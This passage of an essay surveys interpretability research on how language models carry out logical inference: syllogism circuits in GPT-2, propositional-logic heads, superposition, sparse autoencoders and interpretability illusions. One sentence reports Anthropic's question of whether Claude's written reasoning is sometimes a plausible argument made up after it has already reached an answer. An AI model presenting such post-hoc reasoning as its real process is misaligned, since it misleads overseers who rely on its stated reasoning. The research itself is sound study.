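She then uses activation patching, an interchange intervention that doesn't require her to propose an algorithm first. She runs the model on the second prompt but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output on the first. Suppose δ is 2 on the first prompt, −1 on the second, and 0.5 after the replacement. The replacement has restored (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/2 of the difference. She repeats this for every head. A large effect means the head carries something that differs between the prompts. But changing B to Q both breaks the link between the premises and removes a repeated letter, so she can't tell from the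 result which of these the head responds to.

The last stage is ablation, in which researchers replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, so that it no longer carries information specific to the current prompt. They call a circuit *necessary* if δ falls when they ablate its heads, and *sufficient* if δ survives when they ablate the other heads. They choose which prompts to average over and how much of δ has to survive. As with the transistors in the chip, a part can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. A sufficient set of heads usually still relies on units outside the attention heads, which keep running during ablation.

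Finally, the researcher names the circuit and its heads. A program with no concept of validity could do everything between the choice of prompts and this step if she told it to compare the last letter of the second sentence with the last letter of the first.

### Barbara in GPT-2

Kim, Valentino and Freitas used this method to look for Barbara in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024). Their main model was GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads that is far weaker than current models. They wrote 90 prompts with letters, 90 with true everyday premises and 90 with false ones. An answer counted as correct if the model scored C higher than B, so guessing would be right half the time. On Barbara the model was right 67 per cent of the time.

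Kim and colleagues made two kinds of change to the prompts. *Middle-term corruption* replaces the second B with a new letter, as in the example above. Patching then pointed mainly to two heads, and they examined one of them closely, head 10 in layer 11. At the position of C in the second premise, this head attends most to the second B. They calculated how its output would affect the score of each letter of the alphabet and found that it lowers the score of whichever letter it reads, so they called it a suppression head. It depends on four earlier induction heads, a common type that finds a previous occurrence of the current token and reads what followed it. These are active at the second B because B has already occurred.

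*All-term corruption* replaces all three letters but keeps the form, so patching shows which heads carry particular letters to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Nine heads stood out. Three of them copy C forward, one lowers the score of B, and five work against C, mostly by copying B. Kim and colleagues put the pieces together like this:

1. Early heads raise the score of B, because "A are" came just before B in the first premise.
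2. Induction heads register that B occurs twice.
3. The suppression head lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, and C overtakes B.

They describe this as an error-correction mechanism and say it differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference.

Removing the circuit's heads lowered δ, and keeping them while ablating every other attention head restored the model's original performance. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters and when "Each A is B" replaced "All A are B".

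With ordinary words, the circuit was necessary both for syllogisms with true premises, such as "all men are humans, all humans are mortal", and for those with false ones, such as "all pilots are people, all people are blond". But it was sufficient only when the premises were true. Kim and colleagues inferred that heads outside the circuit bring in what the model has learned about the world. As evidence, they changed only the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect whether C scores higher than B. On average, δ stayed the same with letters but fell by 0.66 with words, although the size of the fall varied widely between prompts. So the model responds to irrelevant content, but this test doesn't identify the heads responsible.

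Among the other models tested, two of the Pythia models and a Llama model showed a similar pattern. In two Qwen models, the suppression happened at the end of the prompt instead. The Llama and Qwen models got every letter syllogism right, but the larger Pythia model got only 30 per cent right, which is worse than guessing. So a similar pattern of suppression doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Barbara is one of 256 forms of syllogism, which differ in their use of "all", "no", "some" and "some … not" and in the order of their terms. Traditional logic counts 24 as valid (*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). Modern logic accepts only 15, because the other nine assume that the classes they mention have members. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) examines this issue in language models. Kim and colleagues tested their circuit on all 15 forms, and the table gives eight of the results.

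| Form | Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% | yes | yes |
| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are C. | 68% | yes | yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are C. | 68% | yes | yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C. | 67% | yes | yes |
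| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C. | 59% | yes | no |
| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 43% | yes | yes |
| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C. | 8% | no | no |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C. | 4% | no | no |

Kim and colleagues report that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model's accuracy is at least 60 per cent. This is true, but only four of the 15 forms meet that threshold, and none of the four contains a negative. The claim also depends on the choice of threshold, because the circuit is not sufficient for Celarent, on which the model's accuracy is 59 per cent.

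### Following the syllogism or matching the words

The rule "lower the score of the repeated word and copy the other one" operates on words, and it produces fallacies as readily as valid conclusions. From "all P are M" and "all S are M" it yields "all S are P". The earlier fallacy about cats and dogs has this form, which is invalid because neither premise covers every M (in that case, every animal).

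Kim and colleagues did not test this or any other invalid form. Their corrupted prompts come closest, since C doesn't follow from "all A are B" and "all Q are C". But in those prompts no letter appears at the end of one premise and the start of the next, so a rule about repeated letters predicts the same drop in δ as a rule about syllogisms.

Their accuracy figures suggest that GPT-2 Medium might not commit this fallacy, though not because it reasons correctly. In four of the valid forms, including Cesare and Camestres, B ends both premises, just as M does in the fallacy. The model got these right 4 to 24 per cent of the time, so it usually scored B above C. If it treated the fallacy in the same way, it would complete "all S are" with M and repeat a premise. One possible reason for its preference for B is that the suppression head works at the position of C. In these forms the second B comes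 after C, so the head cannot read it, because a head can read only its own position and earlier ones.

Cesare provides the clearest sign that the model is not following logical rules. The premises are "all A are B" and "no C are B", and the prompt ends with "no A are". The model scored B higher than C in about 92 per cent of cases, which gives "no A are B". That contradicts the first premise unless there are no As.

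The scoring raises another difficulty. In Barbara, B counts as the wrong answer, but "all A are B" is the first premise, so it follows from the premises. It is wrong only by the convention that a syllogism's conclusion leaves out the middle term, so the "error" that the circuit corrects is repeating a premise rather than committing a fallacy.

A better test would keep every letter in place and change only what makes the argument valid. GPT-2 Medium does best on the syllogism Datisi, "Some B are A. All B are C. Therefore, some A are". Changing "all" to "some" makes C an invalid conclusion. For example, some animals are cats and some animals are dogs, but no cats are dogs. B still follows, because if some B are A, then some A are B. A circuit that only matches letters would give C the same advantage in both prompts. If the advantage shrank or disappeared in the second prompt, the model would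 be responding to something that matters for validity, and patching between the two prompts could show which heads were responsible. This test, like finding the adder in the chip, requires the investigator to know what to look for.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, ran a behavioural test of this kind with a different inference. One prompt was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and its partner replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner." "Sam made dinner" follows from the first prompt, but "Ann had lunch" does not follow from the second. They pointed out that two word-matching circuits already known from other research would produce both conclusions. One picks the name that has not yet been repeated, and the other copies the words that followed that name earlier. They gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 models with 0.5 to 32 billion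 parameters. Most of the models produced the predicted words for most of the prompts, valid or not. Some did so less often for the invalid prompts, but their other answers tended to be near misses, for example with the wrong tense, rather than better logic.

This is good evidence that we can learn little about how a model reached a conclusion from the conclusion's validity alone. It doesn't show that the models use those two circuits, because Chan and colleagues didn't look inside the models or test syllogisms. They also tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been further trained to follow instructions. A textbook may contain a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake, so a base model that reproduces a fallacy may be predicting its text correctly. Chan and colleagues therefore object to drawing conclusions about other models from base models,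 citing Kim and colleagues' work as one example. In the terms used earlier, training has made a base model conform to the patterns of written text, which only partly overlap with the rules of logic.

### Rules, facts and a question

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied larger models and a task with more steps. A typical prompt contains two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", three facts, "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true", and a question about the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that begins "A is true". To write the first letter, it has to find the rule that ends in C and then the fact that makes the rule apply. The two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, were given only rules with "or" and wrote correct proofs about 70 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively.

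The second prompt in each pair changes only the question, from C to E, so that the proof should start with D. Hong and colleagues used patching to find 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, which they sorted into four families. The last column of the table shows the model's preference for the right letter when one family was missing from the circuit, as a percentage of its normal preference. A value of −100 per cent means the model favoured the answer to the other question as strongly as it normally favours the right one.

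| Family | Where a typical head puts its weight | Preference left without the family |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | over 85% on the last letter of the relevant rule | −97% |
| Rule-moving | about 50% on the letter in the question | −40% |
| Fact-processing | about 60% on the relevant fact | 17% |
| Decision | about 80% on the letter that starts the proof | −111% |

With all 13 heads in place, the preference was 94 per cent of normal, so Hong and colleagues called the circuit sufficient. But they had kept the other heads active, fixed at their values from the other question's prompt, which contained the same rules and facts. The 13 heads are therefore enough to make the model answer one question and not the other, given everything the two prompts have in common.

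Patching experiments, as well as attention weights, support the names of these families. For instance, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and patched only the part of each head that lets it find a position. The rule-locating heads had the largest effects. When the researchers swapped the truth values of the facts instead, the fact-processing heads had the largest effects.

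Hong and colleagues' most relevant result for logic comes from Gemma-2-27B, which handled both "and" and "or" and was right 86 per cent of the time. With the facts above, a proof about "A or B implies C" should start with A, which is true. If the rule is "A and B implies C", the proof should start with B, because B is the reason the rule doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues changed only this one word and found a group of heads that respond to the change and strongly influence the answer. The syllogism circuit lacks this sort of evidence. They describe their analysis of Gemma-2-27B as partial. They also trained small three-layer models on the same problem, and these reached nearly perfect accuracy without dividing the steps so clearly between parts, so a network can do the task without a separate part for each step.

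Later work covered more of logic. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 11 kinds of rule, with prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". They tested two Qwen3 models, a Llama model and a Mistral model on 20,000 pairs of prompts. In all four models, the facts mattered mainly in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. This pattern stayed the same when the prompt gave the formula before the facts, so it doesn't just reflect the prompt's layout.

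Chen and colleagues named three types of head: those that mark boundaries between clauses, those that gather information within a clause, and those that fetch truth values. The names fit some models better than others. In the Qwen3 models, ablating these heads did much more damage than ablating randomly chosen ones. In Llama, ablating eight heads of any type lowered accuracy to about the same level, and Mistral did badly even when random heads were ablated.

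Like the brain researchers who discarded trials with wrong answers, they analysed only pairs in which the model got both prompts right. When the facts came first, this kept about 75 per cent of the pairs for Qwen3 but only 35 to 38 per cent for the other two models. A model that answered "True" or "False" at random would get both right a quarter of the time, so some of these successes may have been luck. They also did not determine what the units outside the attention heads compute. Those units may compute "or" and "not" from the truth values that the heads supply, in which case the part that applies the logical rule is still unidentified.

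### Backward through a tree

Researchers can describe a network more completely if they train a small one themselves. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths through branching trees of 16 numbered points. Each prompt listed the connections in a tree, then a goal and the starting point at the root, and the network had to write out the path between them. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees.

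Suppose the tree includes the connections 3→7, 7→12 and 12→5, the root is 3 and the goal is 5. The first layer stores each connection at its end point, so the position of 5 also records 12. The final position of the prompt receives a copy of the goal, 5. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 5 and adds 12 to the final position, and the third finds the one that ends in 12 and adds 7. Since 7 comes directly after the root, the network's next output is 7. Each layer after the first works back one connection from the goal, so six layers can cover at most five connections.

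Brinkmann and colleagues called the heads that do this "deduction heads". If we read 12→5 as "all 5s are 12s", the network's steps are like going from "whales" to "mammals" to "animals", which amounts to repeated use of Barbara. But the same numbers could stand for rooms in a building, and the network's steps would be identical.

They tested their account with causal scrubbing, a stricter kind of patching. According to the account, the head in the third layer contributes only the point two steps above the goal. They therefore replaced the head's output with its output from a different tree in which that point was the same. If the account is right, this swap should change nothing, whereas ordinary patching looks for changes in behaviour. When they tested the heads this way on paths of up to five connections, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance. This is stronger support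 than showing that removing the heads does damage, because swaps based on a mistaken account of what a head contributes would usually make the network perform worse.

For longer paths, the network builds other parts of the path at positions in the prompt that it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas, and then joins them. Replacing the contents of those positions had no effect on paths of up to four connections and a large effect on paths of more than five. As a fallback, the network also favours points that directly follow the current one and are not dead ends, which is often a good guess. A correct path can therefore come from chaining or partly from guessing, and only examining the network's internals can show which.

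This task is better than the syllogism prompts at testing whether a step is justified. At a fork, both branches are connected to the current point, but only one leads to the goal. However, every tree contained a path to its goal, so the network never had to detect that a goal was unreachable. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the connections from the tips of the branches towards the root, and they don't claim that large language models work the same way.

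Later theoretical work found that the depth limit depends on requiring the network to find the whole path at once. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a single-layer transformer that finds such paths, forwards or backwards, by producing one step at a time and reading its own earlier steps.

### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Anthropic traced a two-step inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model represented "Texas" as an intermediate step, which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not require. The researchers could manipulate this step as well as observe it. They drew the steps as an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal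 patterns contribute to which others and to the output.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, describes how to check such graphs. The prompt "the opposite of small is" normally leads to "large". When the researchers replaced the values they had labelled "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model's output was "little". It still used "small" but applied a different relation to it, as expected if the word and the relation were separate parts of the computation.

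This example differs from the others because the prompt doesn't contain the premises. The model learned from its training text that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The step also depends on what "capital" and "state" mean, so it is closer to what Sellars called material inference than to a syllogism. An intermediate representation of "Texas" shows that the answer is more than a stored pair of words, but a chain of two associations could also pass through "Texas". The evidence for inference would be stronger if the same representation led to different answers when the question asked for the state's capital, governor or largest city. The antonym experiment is encouraging because it varied the relation in this way.

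### Believable conclusions

Neither the syllogism circuit nor the Dallas example tests whether a model can tell a valid argument from an invalid one. Psychologists have long tested this in people by using arguments whose validity conflicts with the believability of their conclusions, as Goel's team did in the scanner. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did the same with ten instruction-tuned language models. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible pairs of premises. About 42 per cent were valid, and half had a true conclusion. One valid syllogism with a false conclusion was "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats".

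The results for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters were typical. When it had to answer at once, its accuracy was:

| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

It therefore did 39 points better on valid arguments when the conclusion was true, and 31 points better on invalid ones when the conclusion was false. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the two gaps to get a content effect of about 0.35, on a scale where 0 means that belief has no influence on the answers and 1 means that it fully determines them. Matching words alone could not produce this table, because a model that only matched words would ignore whether conclusions were true. Belief alone could not produce it either, because the model was right more than half the time even when belief favored the wrong answer.

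To find out where the bias comes from, they averaged the model's activations over all the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They found a second direction by comparing statements the model called true with ones it called false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either direction could reverse the model's answers on both tasks. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The validity direction had little in common with directions for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks. The more similar the validity and truth directions were, the larger the content effect tended to be.

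Bertolazzi and colleagues take this to show that the models represent validity and plausibility but mix them up. However, they defined the "validity" direction by the model's own answers, right or wrong, and it had almost no effect in early layers, so it might represent only the verdict the model is about to give, like the brain activity of a volunteer about to press the key for "valid". Some of the similarity between the two directions might also come from the answer words, since "valid" and "true" often appear in similar sentences.

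Still, the overlap has practical uses. Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the content effect in Qwen2.5 from 0.35 to 0.07 by adding the average difference between the two tasks to the model's activations, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 82 per cent. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports reducing the effect by adjusting activations. Members of the same group then proposed the problem as a shared task for 2026 at SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions.

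Some entrants used a separate program, rather than the language model, to do the logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracted the form of each syllogism with pattern-matching and a language model, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. It got a perfect score on the first part of the competition. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was poor at syllogisms and strongly influenced by their content, but became useful when it only had to translate them for a theorem prover. Since a system can get a perfect score with a lookup table, the score doesn't show whether a system has a general rule.

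### Reasoning in text

The believability of the content affects models' answers much less when they write out their reasoning first. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that this raised the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 82 to 95 per cent and reduced its content effect from 0.35 to about 0.10. In a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, which had extra training in this kind of reasoning, the content effect fell from 0.21 to almost zero.

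Across the models, the directions for validity and truth were about as similar to each other when the models reasoned in text as when they answered immediately, so their similarity does not explain the improvement. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined activations only at the last token before the verdict, so the cause of the improvement probably occurred earlier, while the models were writing their reasoning.

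Most circuit research, including the work on GPT-2 and on the small tree network, describes how a model computes a single next token. A model that writes "all A are B, and all B are C" and then continues from its own words spreads the inference over many such computations, so an investigator has to examine more than one. The text stores intermediate steps, which makes some of them visible. But Anthropic has asked whether Claude's written steps are the ones it took, or whether it sometimes makes up a plausible argument for an answer it had already reached. An investigator could test a written step by changing it, keeping the premises the same, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

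## Naming parts when representations are distributed

A premise in a prompt has its own place in the text, so an investigator can change only that premise. What a model learned in training is harder to isolate, because thousands of facts may share the same weights. If they do, no single part of the model corresponds to the premise "all whales are mammals", and it is unclear what it would take for a conclusion to follow from that premise rather than another.

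Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not argue that memory works this way.

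### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Their argument starts from three things that people ordinarily assume about beliefs:

- Beliefs are *functionally discrete*, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.
- Beliefs are *semantically interpretable*. Each has a content, which we use to predict what someone will think or do next.
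- Beliefs are *causally active*. They lead to actions and other beliefs, and one belief can do so while another remains idle.

In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We usually assume that there is a fact about which of these he relied on. Chalmers's thought log would need such facts too, because it links each conclusion to the judgements that produced it.

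Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network for which they thought there was no such fact. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a row of ones and zeros, with the subject in the first half. For example, "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

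This network has 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and 5 constants), and many of them contribute to every judgement. No weight or unit is reserved for "cats have fur". Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used that proposition when it judged that cats have legs.

Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many scattered places, and no single difference represented the new proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers thought the networks shared no feature that could be described in terms of units and weights and used to make general predictions.

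### Whether beliefs reappear at a higher level

One reply is that each proposition does produce its own pattern in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep beliefs for years without using them, whereas a pattern lasts only while the network processes the proposition. Critics then suggested that a belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the Clouseau example requires that one belief can be active while another is inactive, and these dispositions can't be separated that way because the same weights underlie them all.

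Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that a network's numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On his view, concepts appear at a higher level of description, as patterns over many units. In a later example, he subtracted the description of an empty cup from that of a cup of coffee, leaving a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves dry granules. No single pattern stands for coffee in every context, but the patterns have enough in common for the word to be useful.

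An engineer can likewise state a property that the two networks share without using semantic words. In each network, the weights and constants together produce an output above 0.9 for the input 11000011 00001111. This property is real even though it belongs to the whole network, just as a car's top speed is real even though it belongs to no single part. But the property doesn't identify separate causes. If a network stored Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train in the same weights, the property would not show which belief he had used.

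Other philosophers disputed how much follows from this. Andy Clark argued that a single belief can be causally effective even in distributed storage. Stich called the proposal clever but did not accept it. In a 2000 paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, Daniel Haybron argued that any difficulty comes from storing many items in the same place, not from spreading each item out. A computer can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but an engineer who knows the addresses can still erase only that sentence. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which exist even though quantum physics doesn't mention them.

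The last comparison is a good answer to the claim that there are no beliefs, but it doesn't identify the premise of a particular inference. In the passage most important to that task, Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their network might contain a hidden code with a discrete part for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely. Researchers have since found ways to look for discrete parts in networks, but mostly in temporary activations rather than in the weights that store lasting beliefs.

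### Three features in two dimensions

Many units respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped that each unit would stand for one. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a possible explanation called superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have coordinates by using directions that are not perpendicular.

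Suppose a layer has two units and must record whether a text mentions whales, violins or taxes. It can give each topic a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- Whales: (1, 0)
- Violins: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Taxes: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's state is the sum of the directions for the topics in the text, each multiplied by that topic's strength. To detect a topic, a later unit multiplies the state by the topic's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the two products. If the total is negative, the unit replaces it with zero. If the text mentions only whales, the totals are 1 for whales and −0.5 for each other topic. The −0.5s are interference, which replacing negative totals with zero removes. This works less well when several topics are active.

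| Topics in the text | State | Whales | Violins | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whales and violins | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whales, and violins at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two topics are both at full strength, each reading falls by half. A weak topic can disappear next to a strong one, and a text about all three gives the same readings as a text about none. No rotation can fix this. A rotation could exactly separate the premises in the rebuilt lamp box because there were only two of them in two dimensions.

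The arrangement is still useful if topics rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in one text out of 20, two or more occur together in only about one text out of 140. But a syllogism requires a system to use two premises at once. If the three directions stood for whales, mammals and animals, they would cancel out when the system represented all three terms of a syllogism in Barbara together.

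Language models have many more dimensions. GPT-2 Small uses 768 numbers to represent each position in a text, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. The interference between any two features can therefore be small, but it adds up when many features are active.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. If topics rarely overlap, most states in the example lie along three lines, and a program could find these lines without knowing anything about whales. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the standard method roughly like this:

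f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

Here x is the list of activations from the model under study. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list, f, whose entries are called latents. The function σ prevents negative values and keeps most latents at zero. The autoencoder then approximates x by adding up the directions of the active latents, which are columns of V. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce the loss, which penalizes reconstruction errors and, through S, the use of too many latents. The researcher chooses the number of latents and λ, which sets the weight of S.

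Two groups applied this method to language models in 2023, and Anthropic researchers used it on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. According to Leask and colleagues, Trenton Bricken's group conjectured in 2023 that an autoencoder with enough latents might find a model's "true features". Finding them would have given researchers a standard list of parts to name, and something close to the discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues doubted.

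### Einstein in pieces

Leask and colleagues tested this hope by checking whether the latents were complete (none was missing) and atomic (none was made of smaller ones). They used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for a Gemma model.

To test whether a small autoencoder's set of features was complete, researchers moved latents into it from a larger one. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, that latent carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest autoencoder was therefore missing features, rather than just representing the same ones more coarsely.

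Larger autoencoders had the opposite problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each combination and describe the same square with a single latent. Because the loss penalises active latents, training favours using one latent per combination, even if the model itself keeps colour and shape separate.

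To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of an autoencoder's 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They then had a language model pick a latent from five options using descriptions of its parts. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the latents' directions.

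Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task, which is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. A coarse and a fine description can also both be correct, as when one biologist counts species and another counts families.

The choice of autoencoder matters for identifying inference. Suppose one autoencoder has separate latents for "whale" and "mammal", and raising the first makes the second active in a later layer. This looks like a step from one thought to another. In a different autoencoder, "mammal" might be one of the pieces of "whale", as "Germany" is of "Einstein". The model would then only be reading out something already present in its representation of whales. Unless something else favours one autoencoder, the number of inferential steps depends on a setting the researcher chose. These results don't rule out a correct set of units.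 Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists, and they did not study the largest autoencoders.

### One network and 45,543 readings

Even when a researcher knows every unit in a network, there can still be many explanations to choose from. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to try all the possibilities. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

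A device can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if it finds either. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which method the network used.

They first removed units and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit on its own. They found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Next they assigned logic gates to the units in each circuit. As with Shagrir's three-level device, the same unit can count as AND or OR, depending on which activations a researcher treats as "on". Each unit's reading also had to fit the readings of the units before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or 45,543 in all. This total excludes readings that only swap 0 and 1, so the lamp box's ambiguity between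 AND and OR would add to it.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for their variables in the network. They found 159 matches with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including at least one for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

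I think the 85 circuits are less troubling than the different readings of one circuit, because those readings assign incompatible steps to the same units on the same inputs. The circuits needn't be rival explanations of the network, since a circuit that works by itself may be only part of what the whole network uses. Similarly, a building may have two staircases that are each enough to get everyone out, and people may use both.

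Méloux and colleagues reply that an explanation might not need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different things but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to control a network can accept this, but the criteria would leave anyone who asks which rule the network follows without an answer.

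Later researchers have found similar problems in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found different circuits when the inputs changed but the task did not. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, which suggests that the search had picked different samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and also found different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether the differences between circuits are harmless, as they sometimes are.

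### A pathway that normally does nothing

Successful interventions can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies a number. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, and the third passes the input to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing h3 in the base with its source value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

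Suppose a researcher replaces only the sum of h1 and h2, and leaves their difference and h3 alone. The sum becomes 5 and the difference is still 1, so the new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention succeeds perfectly, but it does so by using variation in h1, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h2, which is normally silent. The researcher might mistakenly conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units.

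Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. The model normally prefers the right name to the repeated one. They swapped information about the order of the names, which should make the model prefer the repeated one. The table shows how much of the original preference disappeared. More than 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the repeated name on average, and a negative number means its preference for the right name grew.

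| What they replaced | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the units in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole list of numbers after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

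The direction in the units looks suspicious because replacing it had a larger effect than replacing all the units, and much of that effect came from a part that cannot influence anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the layer random weights. The direction in the list of numbers passed the same checks, so they didn't conclude that the method always fails.

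In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They applied the check for a disconnected part to h3, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. Without that part, swapping h3 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly rejects h3. The suspect direction gives 2.6, which is slightly closer to 5. If the researcher first stretches the remaining part back to its full length, both give 5. So in this network, the check can't distinguish the right direction from the suspect one.

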